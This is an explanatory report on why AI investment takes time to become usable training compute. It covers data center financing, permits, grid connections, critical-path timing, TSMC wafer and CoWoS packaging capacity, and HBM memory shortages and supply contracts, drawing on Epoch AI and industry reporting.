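# Physical bottlenecks and lags between AI investment and usable training compute

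## From committed money to a running cluster: the steps and the units

AI companies train their models in data centers, buildings that house specialized chips and the power and cooling to run them. These chips, called accelerators, are made for AI arithmetic and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

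Committed money takes time to become computing power. Before a cluster (a set of chips networked to work on one job) can start a training run, someone has to obtain land, permits, electricity, transformers, a building and the chips themselves. Analysts often use AI spending to forecast how much computing power developers will soon have, but that forecast depends on how these steps go and how long they take.

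### The steps in order

The first step is financing, which lenders usually release in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centers of the AI developer Anthropic. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google TPU systems that draw more than a gigawatt of power, roughly the demand of a million American homes. The lenders release this money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Separate project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five sites. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* explains that a data center developer usually needs a tenant before it can borrow, because lenders judge a project largely by its lease.

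Land and permits come next. Backup diesel generators need an air-quality permit, and the site typically needs water and building permits too. Foley & Lardner call local approvals a major source of delay. In ITPro's *The biggest hurdles for data center contruction*, Rob Laudati of the infrastructure firm Render Networks goes further, calling permits "the long pole in the tent". However, he describes easements, which give a right to use land without buying it, and these seem to apply more to cable routes than to the data center site.

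The power contract depends on the utility and the grid operator, who study whether the network can carry the new load. *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), a guide from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, warns that a customer may not get its full load on the date it requested. Some developers generate electricity on site and use it without passing it through the public grid, which is called behind-the-meter power.

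Meanwhile the developer orders transformers, which change the voltage; switchgear, which routes current and cuts it off in a fault; generators; and chillers. All have long lead times, where lead time is the wait from placing an order, or starting a project, to delivery or operation. Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* reports that one missed delivery can delay testing by six months. It also advises developers to involve the utility during concept design and to get its commitment in writing before approving the final design. Mastt's *Data Center Development*, a vendor's guide, lists these purchases before the final investment decision, so some orders may go out before the owner has formally agreed to build.

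Contractors then put up the building shell and install the electrical and cooling systems. The installation is demanding because AI chips are packed so closely together. A single Nvidia rack (a cabinet) of 72 GPUs is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant has to flow through plates mounted on the chips.

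The chips arrive in racks. Buyers of tens of thousands of chips have typically waited about half a year for them, plus any time manufacturers need to expand production of wafers, memory and packaging. Technicians connect the racks through network switches because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Engineers then test the power, cooling and computers under load, a stage called commissioning, before the first training job starts. In modeling a ten-building site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI assumes six months between the end of construction and full operation.

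Much of this work can overlap. Permit applications can start before the funding closes, and an executive of the cloud company Nebius, in a sponsored article in The Information, described securing sites, customers and capital at the same time. Equipment orders, grid work and construction of the building shell can also go ahead together. The last steps can overlap less, because racks need working cooling, full-load tests need power, and large training runs need the network.

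At large sites, the steps also overlap from one building to the next. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a Texas site of eight buildings, part of the Stargate program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In September 2025, Building 1 was running, construction equipment still stood around Building 2, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a roof. A 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings while contractors were still working on a much larger substation.

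### Power, computing power and cost

The industry measures sites in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), where one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. These are rates at which a site can draw electricity. IT power is what the computers alone can draw, and facility power is the figure for the whole site including cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts one to the other with a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (PUE):

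facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. The difference between the two measures is large enough to mislead readers. For example, the developer of the Shackelford site reports 1.4 GW of IT power, while Epoch AI lists the same site at 2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI puts average power draw at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

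Different chips do different amounts of arithmetic per watt, so a site's electrical power is only a rough guide to its computing power. The common unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI calculates it by adding up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site and dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Each Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power for about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU including servers and networking. Those GPUs are equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, 1,037 MW, but its 818,000 H100-equivalents are fewer than the 1,112,000 at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's 946 MW site in Memphis.

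Epoch AI currently estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the buildings, land and utility works. That is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion, which is nearly the same estimate expressed per gigawatt of server power, because a site with 1 GW of servers has about 1.14 GW of IT power. Actual costs vary with the hardware, its negotiated price and the local labor market. Epoch AI's itemized model of a gigawatt site also assumes grid power throughout, so a private power plant would probably add to the cost. Equipment sellers give higher figures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said up to $50 billion. In Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Young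 Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, put a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion. His 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each come to $32 billion, roughly two thirds of the total, which is also the share Epoch AI gives to servers and networking.

Inexpensive parts can delay an entire data center. A site cannot run without transformers, which make up about 5% of its cost, according to an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The same estimate puts generators and turbines at about 6%.

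### What "capacity" can mean

Reports of AI capacity often fail to distinguish five statuses. An announced site may have only a name and a planned size. A financed site has money that an owner or lender is bound to provide, even if most of it has yet to be paid. At a site under construction, work on the ground has begun. An energized building has live power and working cooling, whether or not its chips are in use. Only the last status, in use for training, matters for new models.

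Stargate shows how far planned power can exceed operating power. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed over 9 GW of planned facility power at seven US sites, with 0.6 GW operating, all at Abilene. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running there, or about 300 MW for the whole facility, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the lowered estimate. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above since March, and one of the few visible hints that they were not fully running was that fewer cars were parked beside them.

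The word "delivered" also has more than one meaning. The Shackelford developer has promised to deliver its first building in late 2026, meaning it will hand the completed building over to the tenant. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings, and Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready.

Grid operators have their own stages for tracking projects. In April 2026 ERCOT had requests for 445.8 GW of large loads, which include more than data centers. Customers had submitted no studies for 321 GW of that, and ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW energized, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Figures for the last stages also differ depending on what they count. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 MW with approval to energize and a monthly peak of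 3,883 MW actually drawn. Its "observed energized" category counts each load at its highest draw ever, so the total is larger than any one month's peaks.

Training is the hardest status for outsiders to confirm, because they often do not know who is using a finished data center or whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' queries.

### The critical path and the binding constraint

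The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, and it sets the finishing date. The following example uses invented durations for a site with 1 GW of IT power that opens all at once, with time counted from the decision to build.

| Step | Months needed | Can start after | Runs from month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | 3 | decision to build | 0 to 3 |
| Land and permits | 6 | financing | 3 to 9 |
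| Power contract and grid connection | 30 | land and permits | 9 to 39 |
| Long-lead equipment | 14 | land and permits | 9 to 23 |
| Building shell | 16 | land and permits | 9 to 25 |
| Electrical and cooling fit-out | 8 | equipment and shell | 25 to 33 |
| Chip delivery | 6 | financing (timed to meet the fit-out) | 27 to 33 |
| Network installation | 2 | fit-out and chips | 33 to 35 |
| Testing | 3 | network and grid connection | 39 to 42 |
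| Setting up the first training job | 1 | testing | 42 to 43 |

The steps would take 89 months if done one after another, but because some overlap, they take 43. The critical path consists of financing, land and permits, the grid connection, testing and job set-up (3 + 6 + 30 + 3 + 1 months). The equipped halls stand idle from month 35 to month 39, when the grid connection is finished. Epoch AI measures build times from the start of construction, which would leave out the first nine months.

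If the building work took half as long, with 8 months for the shell and 4 for the fit-out, the halls would be ready at month 29 instead of 35, but training would still start at month 43. The owner would have paid for faster construction, only for the halls to sit idle for six more months. If the chips also arrived early, $26 billion of servers and networking would be losing value in those halls.

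Suppose instead that the owner keeps the original building schedule and installs on-site generators in 18 months, so power is live at month 27. Training starts at month 39. Power is ready twelve months earlier, but training starts only four months earlier because the building is now on the critical path. Halving the building work would now help, bringing the start forward to month 33.

For a company or an industry, the same idea is called the binding constraint, the only input whose extra supply would raise output now. ambitioncapital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying he had chips in stock that he could not plug in because "I don't have warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings ready with power and cooling. More chips would not have helped Microsoft that quarter. A Stanford course page gives the general rule that usable compute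 grows only as fast as its weakest link. That is roughly right, but the weakest link can differ between companies, and it changes once somebody fixes it.

### How a bottleneck changes growth

A bottleneck can affect the growth of compute in three ways. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Suppose that commitments to buy compute grow at the same rate.

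A fixed lag shifts the growth curve later without changing the growth rate. If commitments grow 2.5-fold a year and each takes one year to become usable, the compute coming into use is always 2.5 times smaller than the compute buyers are committing to at that moment, but it also grows 2.5-fold a year.

Usable compute grows more slowly than commitments while the lag between them is lengthening. If commitments grow at a continuous rate *g* and the lag lengthens by *r* years per calendar year, usable compute grows at *g*(1 − *r*). The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. The extra year makes it three and a half, which reduces growth to about 1.9-fold a year. When the lag stops lengthening, growth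 returns to its old rate, but the added delay remains.

A throughput limit caps how much capacity can be added each year, and in the short run buyers can't raise it by offering a higher price. If the industry can connect at most 10 GW a year, a stock of 10 GW doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third. Suppliers can raise the limit by building factories or power lines, which have lead times of their own.

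To a buyer, a throughput limit can look just like a lengthening lag. A factory that makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order will quote a lead time of three years, and that lead time will grow as long as new orders exceed output. If the lead time is long but steady, the buyer faces a fixed lag and can plan around it. A lead time is therefore of little use for judging growth without its trend and the supplier's yearly output.

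There are several kinds of evidence about these limits. Counts of wafers, memory and packaging set an upper bound on how many accelerators can be made, but don't show when they will be switched on. Order books and grid queues record demand for equipment and power, including requests for projects that will never be built. Satellite images and permits can help establish when a roof or a row of chillers was installed, but not when a training run took place. Case reports show what the fastest builders achieved under conditions that others may not have. Company accounts show when money was spent. Old forecasts and the history of other industries give some idea of how often people have misjudged such limits. Formal models can be used to calculate how a given lag would affect growth if their assumptions hold.

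## Counting chip inputs: logic wafers, advanced packaging and memory

### How an accelerator is made

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Machines in a chip factory, or fab, build circuits on the wafer layer by layer and print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and most of those in AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC names its processes by a nominal size. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use a variant of its 5-nanometer process, and newer accelerators use its denser 3-nanometer process, N3.

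Memory companies separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging connects the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* explains that this close connection gives accelerators the data bandwidth they need.

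A logic fab can't simply take on advanced packaging, which needs different machines and materials. TSMC does it in separate plants, including a Tainan factory it bought from the display maker Innolux and newer buildings in Zhunan and Chiayi, according to *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024), from the news service of the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes a CoWoS shortage that had spread to production equipment and substrates. Nvidia had secured its substrates early, along with T-glass, the glass cloth used inside them, while Google was short of some components.

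### Epoch AI's accounting of 2025

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each input went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers.

On the demand side, Epoch AI estimates accelerator sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices, because the companies don't publish how many they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips and parts that went into inventory, since those also used up supply. It doesn't do this for Google and Amazon, which probably understates their use slightly. It then converts chips into inputs using die sizes, yields (the fraction of units that work), the number of packages per CoWoS wafer and the memory on each chip.

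As an example with invented numbers, suppose a designer sells one million chips, each with two logic dies. If a logic wafer yields 48 working dies, enough for 24 chips, the designer needs about 42,000 logic wafers. Fewer chips fit on a CoWoS wafer because each package holds memory as well as logic. If a CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages, the designer needs about 67,000 CoWoS wafers. At 200 GB per chip, it also needs 200 million GB of HBM.

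On the supply side, Epoch AI allows for manufacturing time by placing logic production about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before. A chip that shipped in early January 2025 would therefore have used a wafer from September 2024. Epoch AI also applies the 8-week lag to HBM, which must be available when packaging starts.

| Input | Basis of the supply estimate | Supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
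|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for its roughly 90% market share | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | Estimates of year-end capacity, joined by straight lines | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | Market size according to the memory maker Micron | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

Those shares come to roughly 400,000 logic wafers and more than 520,000 CoWoS wafers.

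Most of the numbers behind the table are uncertain, including wafer prices, yields, packaging capacity and the lags. Epoch AI gives each one a triangular distribution, with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each and recalculates the shares, which produces a median and a 90% interval. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in how the model is set up. For example, Epoch AI assumes that half of the unfinished chips in inventory are bare logic dies and half already have memory and packaging, which nobody outside the companies can check.

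### Does heavy use show a bottleneck?

Epoch AI infers from AI's share of each input that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025 more than logic did. Most advanced logic wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, so AI companies could in principle have got more by outbidding the makers of those products. AI chips already used nearly all CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so getting more of those required expanding production.

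This is plausible, but the shares alone don't establish it. The HBM figure is the weakest evidence because Epoch AI measures the four designers' use as a share of total HBM sales. Accelerators are the main use for HBM, so that share would be high even if memory makers had idle production lines.

The CoWoS figure is better because it is a share of capacity, so a value above 90% means that few lines stood idle. But TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gives the same ranges and still marks the 2025 number as an estimate. If true capacity were 10% higher, a 90% share would fall to 82%. A factory can also be full without unmet demand if its owner built it to match expected orders.

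A 12% share also doesn't prove that logic wafers were plentiful. It pools several processes, so AI chips could be short of one while phones use most of another. Designers can't quickly switch to a process with spare capacity, because they finalize most chips one to three years ahead, according to TrendForce.

The case for a packaging bottleneck in 2025 must therefore rest on other evidence. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, reported that TSMC was barely meeting demand for CoWoS in May 2024. TrendForce describes a shortage lasting from 2023 into 2026. Given these reports, Epoch AI's conclusion about packaging is probably right.

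### Packaging capacity and the forecasts that missed it

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of each year are below. Epoch AI uses the first three, and the last is a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate reported in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The growth factors are calculated from these estimates.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Midpoint | Growth over the year | Possible range |
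|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6× | 2.2–3.1× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9× | 1.6–2.1× |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 130,000 | 1.9× | 1.6–2.2× |

That is a ninefold increase in three years, or a little more than doubling each year. The computing power of the chips sold has grown even faster, partly because newer chips do more arithmetic per wafer. CoWoS yields are already above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), so nearly all further growth in CoWoS wafers has to come from new lines.

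Most earlier forecasts of capacity at the end of 2026 were too low. In May 2024 TSMC planned to expand capacity by 60% a year, which would have raised it from 14,500 wafers to about 59,000. In December 2024 TrendForce relayed a forecast of 90,000, and in June 2025 DIGITIMES projected 88,000. But in 2024 TechSpot relayed a report that capacity could reach 140,000 to 150,000 by 2026, which was too high.

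The DIGITIMES forecast is the most informative of these because it came with reasons. It put capacity growth in 2026 at 26%, which implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025. That level was right, so the whole error was in 2026, when capacity is now on course to grow by about 86%. DIGITIMES expected Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments to grow more slowly and US export restrictions to cut sales to China. It judged a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. So it underestimated demand, and it assumed that TSMC would build only what customers ordered.

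Later estimates were about 42,000 wafers a month above that forecast, a difference equal to 60% of total capacity at the end of 2025. If they are right, spending can raise packaging supply substantially within about 18 months. This is consistent with equipment lead times, which Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts at no less than seven to nine months from order to delivery. According to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by DIGITIMES, equipment makers saw TSMC's own plan for the end of 2026 rise from 110,000 to over 130,000 wafers a month, with construction crews working around the clock. TSMC presumably also saved time by buying an existing building in Tainan.

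The cost is also modest by TSMC's standards. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC set its capital budget for the year at $60–64 billion. Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items together account for 10–20% of that, or about $6–13 billion.

I would be careful about extending the trend, however.

Estimates for the end of 2027 range from 200,000 wafers a month, which Eastmoney calls the low end, to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028. Growth in 2027 could therefore be from about 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

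### The shift to 3-nanometer wafers

In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had said their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon and had told him not to worry about power (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). "Silicon" could mean wafers or packaging. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argued that it now mostly meant wafers, and described CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, as tight but easing. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells models of the chip industry.

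The main cause was that the large accelerator families were all moving to the same process, N3. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the processors and network switches in Nvidia's new racks. Many high-end phone and PC chips had also not yet moved on to 2-nanometer, according to TrendForce. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which covers 3- to 5-nanometer wafers together and leaves out networking chips. Even so, they show that spare logic capacity can run out quickly.

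TSMC had also been slow to invest. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues, although the AI boom began in late 2022. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. By contrast, TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, according to TrendForce, or about 80% a year. Some of the caution was deliberate. Wei said on the July call that he believed each customer's demand figure but not the total.

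In the short run, the extra wafers have to come from other customers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if there were enough memory and packaging. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer tools to N3, which adds capacity for Rubin but takes it from the process family that Nvidia still uses for Blackwell.

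The evidence that packaging has eased is mixed. In June, TrendForce reported an estimate that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. Outside packaging firms were adding another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. A month later, though, Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both wafers and packaging were still in short supply.

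These accounts are compatible if the two limits are close together. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines are useless without wafers. In that case, a small increase in either input would help some customers, but the supply of the other would soon limit the benefit of a large one. Customers have better alternatives to TSMC for packaging than for wafers. They can use packaging firms such as Amkor or Intel's competing technology, while Samsung and Intel remain behind TSMC at 3 nanometers.

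TSMC's prices are a poor measure of how severe the shortage is. TSMC plans increases of up to 10% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), while some memory prices have risen four- or fivefold. Wei said TSMC avoids increases that large because they would drive his customers out of business. Because TSMC holds prices down, a buyer who offers more money may still not get more wafers.

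### Lead times for fabs and lithography machines

Building a fab takes two to three years, and bringing it up to full production takes another one or two, Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. Investment in a new fab would therefore take three to five years to have its full effect, compared with perhaps 18 months for investment in packaging. Until then, a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, limits output. For this reason, Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years.

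TSMC is expanding N3, although it doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has already reached its target (TrendForce, *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand*, 2026). By October 2026 it had four N3 fabs on the way. The first, in Tainan, is due to start production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and one in Japan in 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). TSMC announced the fourth, also in Tainan, in October 2026, with production due in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). That is 15 to 20 months from announcement to first production, faster than Wei's rule, though some preparation may have come before the announcement and full output will take longer.

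More supply is coming, but it may not close the gap. 박 reported from the same October call that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 郑 (2026) reported a less definite view from Wei, who said customers kept raising their requests and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

New fabs also need EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, suggested in March 2026 that these would be the next bottleneck, according to a discussion on SemiWiki. On a July call with analysts, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. An analyst on the call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028, about one and a half to two and a half years away. The N3 fabs opening in 2027 will therefore have to rely on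 machines from ASML's existing production. By October TSMC described equipment supply as tight, though it still said it had prepared early.

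## Memory shortages and the contracts that decide who gets chips

Nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that TSMC packages with AI chips comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Demand exceeded what the three companies could make in both 2025 and 2026, and they now sell much of their output on multiyear contracts.

### How HBM is made

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker etches thousands of vertical holes through each memory die, fills them with metal and grinds the wafer thin. It then stacks eight, twelve or more dies on a base die that passes data to the processor. One bad die can ruin a stack, so the maker tests the dies before stacking them and the finished stack afterward.

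If each layer is bonded correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 89% of twelve-layer stacks do. The good dies in a failed stack are lost too.

This is one reason a gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The vertical connections and the circuits for a very wide data path also take up space that could have held memory cells. Micron has put the ratio at about three to one for HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, and expects it to rise.

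Growth in HBM therefore takes a lot of wafers away from other memory. In late 2025, HBM was about 20% of SK hynix's DRAM shipments, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). If that share is measured in gigabytes and HBM took three times as many wafers per gigabyte as other DRAM, it used about 43% of the company's DRAM wafers.

### What the makers say about the shortage

SK hynix says its HBM has been sold out since 2023. In October 2025, it said its other memory was also virtually sold out through 2026 and that HBM supply would stay tight in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

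Memory makers' forecasts of how long the shortage would last lengthened during 2026. In June, Micron told investors that it couldn't see when supply would catch up with demand (Fortune, 2026). In July, Samsung said the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen, 2026). By October, SK hynix expected it to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026).

SK hynix also said in October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, more than three years ahead. A year earlier, they had been sold out about 14 months ahead. This increase is what one would expect if orders kept outrunning output. However, 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that signed long-term agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. To reach 2029, SK hynix included demand that it was still negotiating.

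Sellers also gain when buyers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion, and their financial results are better evidence. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year before, and its operating margin was 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% in a single quarter. Neither company can have expanded production nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products.

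HBM buyers usually agree on prices well in advance. Micron had settled both price and volume for its 2026 HBM by December 2025, according to StatementDog's *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. SK hynix had done the same for 2027 by October 2026. In SK hynix's long-term agreements, the price can follow the market within an agreed range.

### Why the makers expand slowly

New memory production needs clean rooms, which take years to build. On its June call Micron also blamed permits and a lack of skilled workers, according to a summary on moomoo, an investing platform.

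Memory makers used to get much of their output growth without new buildings, by shrinking memory cells to fit more on each wafer. Micron was still relying on this for most of its growth in 2026. But each new process now brings a smaller gain, while HBM takes up a growing share of wafers. SK hynix told analysts that more investment and more fabs would not increase supply proportionally, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

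SK hynix opened its M15X fab in Cheongju ahead of schedule in 2025 and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, more than a year later. Its first fab in Yongin is due to start production in 2027. Micron has brought forward construction of a fab in Idaho. It also said in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that a plant in Singapore that assembles and tests HBM would add to supply from 2027. That plant will help with stacking, but it won't increase the supply of memory wafers.

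The makers also remember earlier gluts. An idle memory fab costs almost as much to own as a busy one, so companies tend to keep producing after demand falls, and prices collapse. Fabs ordered during a boom can open during the downturn and make this worse. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, after the last boom ended, but earned 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026.

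SK hynix is now hedging against another glut. It is speeding up work on the shells of its new fabs, including Yongin and another Cheongju site called M17, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. That seems sensible because a shell is the slow part and costs much less than the machines, so the company can expand faster if the boom lasts and hold back most of the spending if it doesn't. In late October SK hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors also feared that slow data center construction would curb AI spending.

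The growth of memory output affects how fast AI computing power can grow. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, counting only the demand that suppliers can meet. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, puts growth in total memory demand at 50–60%. AI companies can outgrow the market for a while by taking memory from makers of phones and PCs, but much of that shift has already happened. The chairman of Adata, which sells memory modules, said HBM and AI servers would take about 70% of DRAM capacity in 2027. If he is right, taking the remaining 30% would raise AI's supply by only 43%, after which it could grow no faster than total output. Computing power could still grow faster than memory if designers used less memory per unit of computing power.

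### From a forecast to a delivered chip

A cloud company or AI developer first tells a chip designer how many accelerators it expects to need. It has to forecast well ahead because land, power and building shells are "often two to three years out", as Jensen Huang said in remarks reported by SiliconANGLE.

The designer combines these forecasts and makes purchase commitments to its suppliers. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that the company's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly to buy memory. The $160 billion increase is about five times Micron's estimate of the entire HBM market in 2025, although it spans several years, reflects higher prices and probably includes other kinds of memory.

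| Nvidia's fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments as of July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

At that quarter's rate, $279 billion would cover almost three years of Nvidia's production costs. By November the commitments had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia risks being left with memory it doesn't need if AI spending falls.

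The memory makers then divide up their output. They had allocated much of their 2027 output by early August 2026, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* (鲍) gives more detail from the same reporting. Buyers paid deposits, the makers settled the quotas internally, and each buyer then learned its share. Buyers typically got 60–70% of what they had originally wanted, with cloud and AI companies served before phone and PC makers. Some companies didn't know that July and August were the key months, and those that did kept quiet because more buyers would have meant smaller shares.

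The designer also reserves CoWoS packaging lines at TSMC, because it can't use the memory without packaging. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026. Nvidia has since arranged more packaging capacity at Amkor and SPIL.

Finally, the chip designer divides the finished chips among its customers. Nvidia keeps most of the details of how it does this private. It has a reason to favor customers with a building and power ready, since they can use the chips and then buy more. It also helps some customers get ready. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with a 4.25 GW campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will have 20-year leases. The campus will use only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions.

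### Does money buy a place in the queue?

Companies can largely secure memory if they commit early, but those that wait until they need it may find little left to buy. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies, and requires deposits so that their plans turn into real orders. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory.

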